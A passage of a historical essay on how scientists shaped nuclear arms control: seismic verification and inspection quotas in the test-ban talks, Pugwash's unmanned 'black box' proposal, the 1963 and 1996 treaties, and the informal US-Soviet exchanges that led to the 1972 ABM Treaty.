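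The experts agreed easily about tests in the air and the sea. According to the CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, they concluded that ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days. Aircraft could take samples sooner if someone knew roughly where to look.

Underground tests were much harder to identify. The experts relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. Seismologists hoped to use this "first motion" to tell the two apart, provided they could see it above the background noise. The Western experts pointed out that an operator could switch a few wires to make upward movement look downward on the record, and so make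 an explosion look like an earthquake. They therefore would not depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Fedorov said his government would not accept that many. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed an intermediate network of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. He expected it to identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons and above.

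The conference recommended a system on Penney's lines. Its five-kiloton threshold was partly a scientific estimate and partly the result of a compromise over how many posts each side would tolerate. The report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like deep explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto.

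### New data and the "big hole"

Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had fired the Hardtack II series, which included eight underground explosions, two strong enough to test the experts' assumptions. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the results were bad. For a given yield, there seemed to be perhaps ten to fifteen times as many comparable earthquakes as the experts had assumed. The first seismic motion was also harder to read. The network they had recommended would identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than five.

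The revision was reasonable in principle. *Time* magazine's account, *Soul-Searching Question*, noted that the original estimate rested on a single test. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, tells officials that the new data were considerably more reliable. But officials could accept the seismology and still find it convenient. The memorandum also records a discussion of public relations, including the argument that if the talks had to fail, it would look far better for them to fail over controls than over the link between a test ban and general disarmament.

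Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number for those two countries at approximately zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several estimates that each made the count too high. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated what a dense network could detect and how strong a signal an explosion would produce.

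Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, raised a more troubling possibility. A bomb in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If it goes off in a large enough cavity, the rock flexes and springs back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, cavity decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Killian appointed another panel, under Lloyd Berkner, which thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. British and American specialists concluded in the US State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* that the "large hole" required governments to re-examine the system agreed at Geneva.

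Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to break it. The question was fair, but even Bethe, who strongly favoured a ban, took the theory seriously. He and Latter presented it to the Soviet scientists in late 1959, and Bethe later recalled that they seemed stunned. They eventually accepted the theory but denied that anyone could use it in practice. Small British explosions of TNT in cavities supported Latter, and so did American ones in salt in 1960, although with a smaller effect than he had predicted. Building a large cavity proved difficult even without having to hide it. An American project to prepare one for a 100-ton explosion was supposed to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

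The experts could no longer agree even on how to average their measurements. Seismic waves are weak at distances of about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres because a layer deep in the Earth spreads them out. The Americans included readings from this zone when they calculated the size of the Hardtack explosions, and the Soviet scientists left them out. Including these readings made the explosions look weaker and so increased the number of earthquakes that resembled them. The working group attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to its report. Haas's theory predicts that politics will decide an issue when specialists split into camps, as they did here by national delegation.

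### What muffling does to the numbers

A formula that seismologists published in 1992 for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, shows why a tenfold reduction worried people. It relates an explosion's seismic magnitude, *m*, to its yield in kilotons, *Y*:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4, so a 2.5-kiloton explosion in packed rock has a magnitude of about 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 4.75. If a cavity reduces the apparent yield tenfold, the explosion looks like one of 0.25 kilotons on seismometers, with a magnitude of about 4.0. The drop is 0.75 whatever the original yield, because dividing *Y* by ten always lowers its logarithm by one. Since magnitude is logarithmic, the recorded ground motion becomes about 5.6 times smaller.

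Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. In 1962 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0. To detect the muffled explosion, a monitoring system would therefore have to rule out about 130 more earthquakes a year. The older estimates, based on records from 1932 and 1936, were 100 and 600, a difference of 500. With Latter's factor of 300, the explosion's magnitude would fall below 3, and the network would probably miss it.

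These figures exaggerate the work for inspectors, since seismologists could rule out many earthquakes by their depth or location. The formula also differs from the one negotiators used. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. Its experts, using data from Nevada, equated this with about 19 or 20 kilotons, but the same magnitude corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons in the harder rock of Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests. Nobody in the talks seems to have realised that the threshold would have restricted Soviet testing much more tightly than American testing.

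### Black boxes

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva talks collapsed in January 1962. Negotiations moved to a new committee of eighteen nations. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the committee two draft treaties, both of which the Soviet Union rejected. One banned all tests and included monitoring stations and inspections, and the other banned tests everywhere except underground.

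A week later the tenth Pugwash conference opened in London. It followed a smaller Pugwash meeting on disarmament in Cambridge, which the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) describes in *Pugwash 1962* as very different in purpose and character. In London, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes. Each would run without a crew and keep its recording instruments in a sealed container. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in a newsletter that the plan was to put the stations in the main earthquake zones and place the equipment and data collection under some form of international control.

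The proposal addressed fears on both sides. The seal would make it hard for the host country to tamper with the record, and having no crew would mean fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. The biologist Matthew Meselson told a Harvard audience that autumn that Soviet leaders saw secrecy as compensation for American superiority in missile numbers. Bevard (1962), who covered the event for the student newspaper, wrote that the Pugwash participants on the panel still considered inspection the main obstacle to agreement.

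On 28 September, three weeks after the conference closed, Khrushchev raised the idea with Kennedy, crediting it to two British participants, Edward Bullard and William Penney (Khrushchev 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). He called it "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three unmanned stations on Soviet territory, with others near the borders. He was encouraged that prominent American scientists had approved of it.

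This letter is the best evidence that Pugwash influenced the test ban talks, because it is a private document from the time that names the conference. It also predates the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the crisis cannot explain why Khrushchev took up the black boxes. Richards and Zavales place the Soviet offer after the crisis, when it reached the formal negotiations. But Khrushchev insisted that existing national instruments were adequate and that he was accepting the stations only to remove American doubts. He did not say that the scientists had changed his mind about seismology.

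Kennedy replied on 8 October in the *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, agreeing that Bullard and Penney's suggestions were interesting and worth developing. But his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations, and also "a modest number" of inspections, because the stations would leave some events unexplained.

Within a few months each government was attributing the idea to the other side. In December Kennedy wrote that it had reached him as a Soviet proposal. He added that the Americans who signed the statement had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. In January Soviet diplomats called it a Western idea that they had accepted as a favour. Each side presumably wanted credit for making a concession. The Berkner panel had already recommended unmanned stations in earthquake regions in March 1959, so Washington could have proposed something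 similar without Pugwash. The London meeting added a joint endorsement by Soviet and American scientists, which Khrushchev could cite when he agreed to put foreign-monitored instruments on Soviet soil.

That endorsement may also have misled him. He wrote, "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," and concluded that the governments could move ahead quickly. The American signatories had no authority to promise this, and Kennedy had to explain that their agreement meant only that the subject deserved further study.

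### The inspection quota

Khrushchev wrote again on 19 December 1962. He said that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, named three sites for automatic stations and accepted two or three on-site inspections a year. Soviet negotiators had rejected inspections outright since November 1961, so this was a considerable change. Khrushchev believed he was meeting an American offer, because he understood that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections would be enough.

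Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), dated 28 December and released in January, denied this and said Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections. According to Dean's own account in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Kuznetsov asked for two or three inspections and Dean refused. Kuznetsov then reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and Dean decided to say what "small" meant. The misunderstanding may have begun with that word. But Dean was defending himself against a Soviet accusation when he wrote the telegram, and it cannot settle what Kuznetsov heard.

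The numbers changed over two years, as American demands fell and the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and then restored it.

| Period | Inspections a year the United States wanted on Soviet territory | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| First half of 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Dean explained that the United States had based its figures on one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, and American scientists up to 100, which gave 20. Better instruments then justified a reduction to between eight and ten inspections. Dean also worried that a country with only two or three inspections a year would hesitate to use them early, because it would always need to keep one in reserve.

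Dean's ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events can also support the Soviet number. By 1962 American research suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 such events a year above magnitude 4.75, which gives two or three inspections. If the same proportion of earthquakes were unidentified above magnitude 4.0, there would be roughly 40 to 65 such events, which gives eight to thirteen inspections. This calculation is rough, since weaker events are harder to identify, and neither side presented its figure this way. But it suggests that the quota depended on how small or well muffled an explosion the monitoring had to detect. Seismologists' estimates of what a network would miss could not settle how much secret testing a government should be willing to risk.

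The two sides met privately in New York and Washington in January 1963. A US State Department memorandum of their meeting on 22 January shows them repeating the same disagreements. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, asked for ten automatic stations, and Tsarapkin offered three. Foster wanted to discuss how inspections would work before fixing their number, while Tsarapkin wanted to settle the numbers first and accused the Americans of drawing the talks into "a technical jungle". They also disagreed about what the stations, or "black boxes", were for. The Americans and the British wanted them to help distinguish earthquakes from explosions, so they needed them in the most active earthquake zones. The Soviet diplomats said the stations should only check that national networks were reporting honestly, and that three were enough for this.

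By the time the talks ended on 31 January, the United States might have settled for seven stations, according to Richards and Zavales. The student newspaper's *Towards a Test Ban*, published in March, reported that the United States had reduced its demand for inspections to seven as well, while the Soviet Union stayed at three.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Even an agreement on five inspections might not have produced a comprehensive ban. At congressional hearings in March 1963, Romney testified that the planned network could detect most explosions in hard rock down to one kiloton, but that muffling an explosion could weaken its signal by a factor of 200. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and that many senators seemed unlikely to support a complete ban with any inspection quota the Soviet Union would accept.

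The two governments had been close to agreeing on a ban on tests everywhere but underground for some time. In 1959 Eisenhower had proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which would need only simple controls, but Khrushchev had rejected it. In the autumn of 1962 Khrushchev was willing to accept a partial ban if both sides also suspended underground tests for five years. He dropped that condition on 2 July 1963. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and briefly tried once more for a complete ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and learned that they were all away or unavailable. According to *Time*'s *The Spirit of Moscow*, Khrushchev said the time had come to achieve more by attempting less.

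Negotiators finished the text within ten days because they already had a draft, prepared from the partial treaty that the United States and Britain had offered in August 1962, a week before the London Pugwash conference. The final text was almost identical to that draft. The foreign ministers of the three powers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force in October.

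The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. Its five short articles include no provisions for verification because each power expected to detect violations with its own instruments. Black boxes would have helped only with underground explosions, which the treaty still allowed.

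The treaty left out underground tests partly because of verification, but also because powerful institutions on the American side, and probably on the Soviet side too, wanted to continue work that a complete ban would have stopped. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continue, and the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory took a similar position. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

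### Pugwash's share of the credit

British Pugwash states that the London meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the signing of the treaty. Its brochure misdates the signing to October, when the treaty took force. The meeting and discussions did influence the negotiations, but the claim that they influenced the treaty is much weaker. The black-box proposal passed the first stage of uptake because officials in three capitals discussed it, and the second because the Soviet government adopted a version of it, but it did not appear in the treaty's text.

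Concern about fallout explains the treaty's scope better than anything Pugwash proposed. The treaty bans only the explosions that spread radioactivity across borders, so von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty. Pressure over fallout was also at its height when the leaders were deciding. Governments tested more nuclear weapons in 1962 than in any other year, and that spring several American scientists warned that milk might need protection from radioactive iodine. Scientists deserve some credit for this pressure, but it belongs mainly to people such as Pauling, who campaigned in public.

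Rubinson found that Pugwash appears most prominently in histories of the antinuclear movement and studies of its international connections. Both cover the test ban, but for different reasons. Public opposition to fallout helps explain why leaders wanted a treaty, while private contact among scientists helps explain why those leaders spent the winter of 1962–63 trying to include underground tests in it. Historians who don't separate these two influences can easily credit Pugwash with the result of a campaign it did not lead.

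The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise, as Richards and Zavales argue and Khrushchev's December letter suggests. But it was not enough by itself, since the inspection talks failed three months later. The final step came when Khrushchev stopped insisting on a pause in underground tests. The black boxes are unlikely to have been a reason for this decision, because he had offered them as a way to include underground tests in the ban.

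The overlap between Pugwash and government makes it harder to divide the credit between them. Penney had designed the 1958 network as a British delegate, and four years later Khrushchev credited him with an idea from a private conference. American officials readily dismissed the proposal. Dean told Kuznetsov that he was "highly skeptical" of the Pugwash reports because no trained American seismologist had attended. The objection was damaging because the proposal concerned seismology, and the organisers could have prevented it by inviting an American seismologist.

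Pugwash kept working on the problem at its next conference, held in Dubrovnik in September 1963. The proceedings, which it sent to heads of state, contain a plan for extending the ban underground (Pugwash, 1963). Under the plan, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would exchange their records of earthquakes and explosions, and specialists from several countries would run an international station in a quiet location. Governments built a system of shared records more than thirty years later, with a different group of scientists.

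### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

The method the Geneva experts had lacked arrived just too late. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that when an explosion and an earthquake produce P-waves of the same size, the explosion produces much weaker surface waves, which spread along the ground. A study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, published in 1963, found that most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any comparable explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If governments had built the Geneva network, it would have done about ten times better than that.

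Better science gave specialists something to agree on, though it did not produce a treaty by itself. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Governments nominated its members, who came from both blocs and from neutral countries. Their instructions excluded the question of whether such a system would be good enough to verify a test ban, which kept them away from the political judgement that had entangled the Bethe panel and the experts of 1958.

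The group tested its design with real stations and data. It ran trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive treaty in the same city. In the third trial, a core of primary stations sent data continuously to an international centre, and a larger number of auxiliary stations supplied recordings on request. Negotiators could see how the system performed before they committed their governments to it.

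Scientists working unofficially also played a part in these years. In May 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, invited an American environmental organisation to verify the Soviet Union's pause in testing. American seismologists set up instruments about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. A congressman displayed their first recording in the House of Representatives, which voted in July to join the pause. By admitting the seismologists, the Soviet government showed that it could accept foreign monitoring on its territory. The design for a worldwide network was the work of the official group, which had been developing it for a decade.

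The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and includes the group's two-tier arrangement. A protocol lists the locations of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and adds networks that detect sound in the air and oceans and radioactive particles in the air. The black boxes never became part of a treaty. The group had an official mandate and twenty years to prove that its system worked, while the Pugwash scientists had a few days in London and no seismologist on the American side. The treaty also decides on inspections by vote, rather than by the quotas that had been argued over earlier. Any party may request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve.

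The Geneva negotiations still ended without consensus on 9 August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. President Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

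The treaty has still not entered into force. On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, as CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced, but entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. The monitoring network already operates, although The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes funding problems that threaten its work. No state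 can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

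## The ABM Treaty: how an argument passed from American to Soviet scientists

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), the interceptors that destroy nuclear missiles or their warheads in flight. Each government promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's missiles. American strategists and scientists had worked out the reasoning for this around 1960, and Soviet officials at first rejected it. Scientists had offered a device for checking a treaty in the test ban talks, but this time they offered a reason for wanting one. It is still uncertain how widely that reasoning spread in Moscow and whether it influenced the people who made the decision.

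### Why a defence could be dangerous

A country that relies on its power to strike back will try to restore that power if a rival's defence weakens it. Usually the simplest way is to build more warheads.

Suppose, with invented prices, that an extra warhead costs $8 million and an interceptor, including its share of the radars, costs $10 million. Interceptors sometimes miss, so the defender plans to fire two at each warhead. It therefore spends $20 million to cancel a weapon that cost $8 million. If it buys 200 interceptors for $2 billion, its rival can buy 100 more warheads for $800 million, and as many will get through as before. The defender wins this contest only if

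*n* × *I* < *W*

where *n* is the number of interceptors fired at each warhead, *I* is the price of an interceptor and *W* is the price of a warhead. In this example an interceptor would have to cost less than $4 million. Decoys make the sum much worse. If nine balloons travel with each warhead and radar cannot tell them apart, the defender must fire 20 interceptors, at a cost of $200 million, to be equally sure of hitting the real one.

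The rival also has to guess how well the defence works, and a cautious planner guesses high. A country with 100 warheads that expects to lose half of them will increase its arsenal to 200. If the defence stops only one in ten, 180 will reach the defending country, 80 more than if it had built no defence. Something like this happened in the 1960s. The Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and built 64 of them. According to von Hippel, the United States responded with missiles that carried several warheads each, adding thousands in all to overwhelm the Soviet system.

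A shield could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200. If neither side has a defence, all 200 can reach the attacker and destroy its main cities, so neither government has a reason to strike first. If each side has a defence that can stop 200 warheads, the attacker escapes unharmed. Each government then knows that it could strike first safely but could not retaliate if it were attacked, and that the other is in the same position. A false alarm that leaders might otherwise have waited out would give them a reason to launch.

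This result depends on how many warheads survive the first strike and how many the defence can stop. If 600 survived, perhaps because they were on submarines, a defence able to stop 200 would still let 400 through, and attacking would be suicidal. A defence is most destabilising when the retaliatory force is small or easy to destroy. Its effect also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around cities weaken deterrence, but those around missile silos strengthen it by helping the victim's weapons survive, so opponents of a national shield could accept some kinds of missile defence.

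### Adler's account of an American idea

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this reasoning to a national epistemic community that formed in the United States in the 1950s. The community was an alliance of factions, some of which thought wars came from clashes of national interest, while others thought weapons themselves created tension. They agreed on the value of arms control in the short term, which was enough for them to work together. The community fits Haas's definition only loosely, because its members agreed more about what to do next than about why wars happen.

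Part of the work began at RAND, where Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and, later, missiles. His studies made vulnerability the central question for strategists there. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how rivals could each gain from restraint. The physical scientists reached similar conclusions by another route. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, an official review of American defences in 1957. He wrote that the study convinced him that protecting the American people in a nuclear war was not really feasible.

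Around 1960 a seminar on arms control at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought many of these people together. Evangelista lists Schelling, Wiesner, Henry Kissinger, Walt Rostow, McGeorge Bundy and the chemist Paul Doty among the participants. The journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in autumn 1960. An enlarged version came out as a book in early 1961, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out, which was extraordinary for such a specialised work.

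Several members of the seminar took posts under Kennedy, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to share their view of the arms race. He spoke of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons. Adler argues that the government then chose the community's ideas as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union, while its members privately passed the same ideas to Soviet colleagues. Most senior officers were unconvinced. They thought it odd that the United States should perhaps leave its cities undefended even if it learned how to defend them.

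### Millionshchikov changes his mind

At the twelfth Pugwash conference, held in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper, *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race*. Many of the Soviet participants appear to have first encountered the argument in this paper. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical. Wiesner later admitted that the Americans themselves had only begun to assess what ABMs would do.

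The conference was too large and too short for arguments that could change minds, but a smaller forum, the Soviet-American study group, was already in preparation. Doty became chairman of its American committee in 1963, according to *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the archive of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Ford Foundation gave the group money, and Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, informally and off the record, and continued until 1975.

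Later that year, Millionshchikov had grown sympathetic to the American view. Two American scientists who met him before and after this change credited the informal meetings in between. Accounts of his opinions vary, and the two witnesses may have overestimated how persuasive their own side was. But they described a change in one man's views between dates they could name, which is unusually specific for a claim about private diplomacy. Von Hippel reports in *Arms Control Physics* that the Americans in these conversations also proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. He says that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who directed Soviet research on nuclear fusion, later helped to persuade their government.

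The contacts then weakened. At the end of 1967, Doty regretted that the two groups had been unable to keep in close touch for three years, during which the United States had sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam. An American intelligence report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), describes Millionshchikov's long effort to get official clearance for a meeting in Moscow. Evangelista found that Soviet participants also disagreed publicly at a 1967 conference, where a leading scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a military official argued against it. The dispute came to the attention of political leaders.

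### Three days in Moscow

The study group met at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Seven Americans attended, including Doty, Wiesner, Ruina, Kissinger (then a Harvard professor and White House consultant) and the weapons analyst George Rathjens. The American delegation's record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, is the best evidence of what each side said.

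On 5 December, before the visit, members of the group discussed it with staff from the State Department and other agencies. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of the group thought the most useful result would be to persuade the Soviet government to begin official talks. The American government had already proposed talks and was waiting for an answer. On 7 December, Doty hurriedly sent Millionshchikov some papers and a list of questions because he had just learned that a colleague was leaving that night to see Millionshchikov (Doty, 1967).

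Doty opened the discussion of strategy by saying each side needed a secure ability to strike back and should not seek the ability to disarm the other. He thought thin defences would not upset this balance if they stayed thin, but neither side could be certain that they would. He also noted that the relative cost of attack and defence was changing, which weakened the simplest version of the economic argument. Ruina described multiple warheads as essentially a way to penetrate defences, and said Soviet ABM work had surely encouraged their development. Rathjens confirmed that the new American missiles were a response to that work and conceded that his country might be overreacting.

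Wiesner explained why reducing offensive weapons would not remove the problem. He had once suggested that each country keep between 100 and 200 missiles. At that level even a mediocre defence would be extremely unsettling, because it might stop many of the missiles that survived an attack. But if both sides gave up all their offensive weapons under inspection, a defence could be useful as protection against a few weapons built in secret.

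Some of the Soviet participants were unpersuaded. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, asked the group to imagine a screen that stopped everything, which he said everyone would welcome. He doubted that defences led to better offensive missiles, but conceded that they might affect the number. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineering specialist, repeated at length the Soviet position that improving defences was right at every level of armament and perfectly moral. He also denied that ABMs had caused the move to multiple warheads.

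The Soviet side did accept ABM systems as a suitable subject for an agreement. Millionshchikov's agenda included ways of reducing them and "keeping them thin". But he and the historian Vladimir Khvostov wanted to limit defensive and offensive weapons together, and they were pleased to hear the Americans agree. Khvostov remarked that this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. A paper by Wiesner had set out four choices: let the race continue, ban defences and freeze offensive weapons, ban defences and reduce offensive weapons, or limit both at once. Khvostov preferred the last, and the governments later chose something close to it. On this question the Americans had moved towards a long-standing Soviet position, so persuasion went both ways.

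Vietnam took up all of the second day and part of the third. When Doty finally asked whether the Soviet Union could foresee a point when it would stop building, Millionshchikov answered that reductions depended on confidence and returned to the war.

Who attended the meeting mattered at least as much as what was said there. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Shchukin as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production. The observers at the back included a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff who handled disarmament, a KGB colonel and an official from the Foreign Ministry. They took no part in the discussion, but officials who answered to the leadership had now heard the argument themselves, so it no longer depended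 on Millionshchikov to reach the Soviet military.

Kissinger's later conduct is a reason not to assume that they believed it. He had sat through the same discussion, but in May 1969, as national security adviser, he told President Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

### Scientists against Sentinel

Three months before the Moscow meeting, the United States had announced its own missile defence. According to the National Security Archive, President Johnson acted under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and from members of Congress alarmed by the Moscow system. Rathjens and Kaysen add that he feared the Republicans would make an issue of it in the 1968 election. The system, Sentinel, would have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Officials said it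 was meant to protect the country against a small attack by China.

Government science advisers had helped stop two earlier systems from inside the executive branch. This time they lost, and many took their objections to the public. In March 1968, Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, and Hans Bethe published "Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. The article explained to general readers what specialists had mostly discussed in private.

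Garwin and Bethe concentrated on cheap countermeasures available to an attacker. Sentinel's long-range interceptors would meet warheads far above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow a light object. A foil balloon would travel beside a warhead at the same speed, and radar may not be able to distinguish them. An attacker can also scatter fine wires that reflect radar, or set off a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which ionises the air and blocks radar. The defender can wait for the atmosphere to slow the balloons and reveal the warhead, but by then only seconds remain, so an interceptor can protect only a small area around its base. Garwin and Bethe also expected that a light system, once built, would lead to demands for a much larger one.

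Neither side in this dispute could test its claims properly. Wiesner called Sentinel "that Edsel of ABM's", after an unsuccessful Ford car, but he also told *Time*, in *The ABM*, that the experts lacked vital data, so they "just pick some numbers that seem rational" and use them to support whatever point they want to make. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that the debate was one-sided, estimating that about 90 percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed ABMs.

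Many Americans first took notice because of where the army planned to put the missiles. Mack, whose colleagues at the University of Washington had also been writing about ABMs, found the proposed sites through letters to local newspapers and city officials. According to *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), he reported in early summer 1968 that at least seven of the first ten announced locations were very close to population centres, and a congressman put his findings into the Congressional Record. Some interceptors would carry warheads of up to five megatons, and suburban residents could object to that without knowing any deterrence theory. Von Hippel thinks that Congress started listening to the scientists only after the public became involved.

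In March 1969 the Nixon administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites that gave priority to defending missile silos. The Senate approved its first phase that August only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, rejected the scientists' reasoning and had wanted the full system. Partly because of the scientists' campaign, they now doubted that Congress would pay for it, and they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the number of sites the United States was likely to build.

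### Where the treaty's terms came from

In April 1970, the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) proposed limiting each side to one or two ABM bases. The Soviet delegation immediately accepted low limits in principle. The next two years of bargaining over defences were largely an attempt by the Pentagon to withdraw the American offer. When it seemed that Congress might fund more sites after all, Laird and Packard pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base. The American delegation later fell back to two to one, but the Soviet side held out for equality.

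The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) states, much as the scientists had argued, that limiting ABMs would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The table compares the treaty's main provisions with ideas that the study group discussed in 1967.

| Treaty provision | Match with the study group's discussion | What official bargaining supplied |
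|---|---|---|
| Article I: no defence of the whole territory | Close: both groups discussed keeping defences thin | The formal ban |
| Article III: two sites, each with up to 100 interceptors, one around the capital and one around missile silos | General aim only | The number, size and location of the sites |
| Article V: no sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | General aim only | The list, and freedom to do research short of testing |
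| Article XI: further talks on offensive weapons | Close: both groups wanted to limit attack and defence together | A separate interim agreement on offensive missiles |
| Article XII: verification by national technical means, without interference or concealment | Close: the American agenda asked how far "unilateral verification" could go | Detailed definitions of ABM components |
| Article XIII: a Standing Consultative Commission | Loose: Wiesner wanted continuous talks between the two governments | Its powers and procedures |
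| Article XV: withdrawal after six months' notice | No close match | The clause itself, at American insistence |

The preamble resembles the scientists' argument in its ideas but not in its wording, and the American government was already using the same argument before the Moscow meeting. In March 1967, an American official told NATO allies that large defences on both sides would end in a costlier stalemate (*NAC ABM Briefing*, 1967). The ideas in the preamble could have come from the scientists, but by 1972 dozens of officials could also have supplied them.

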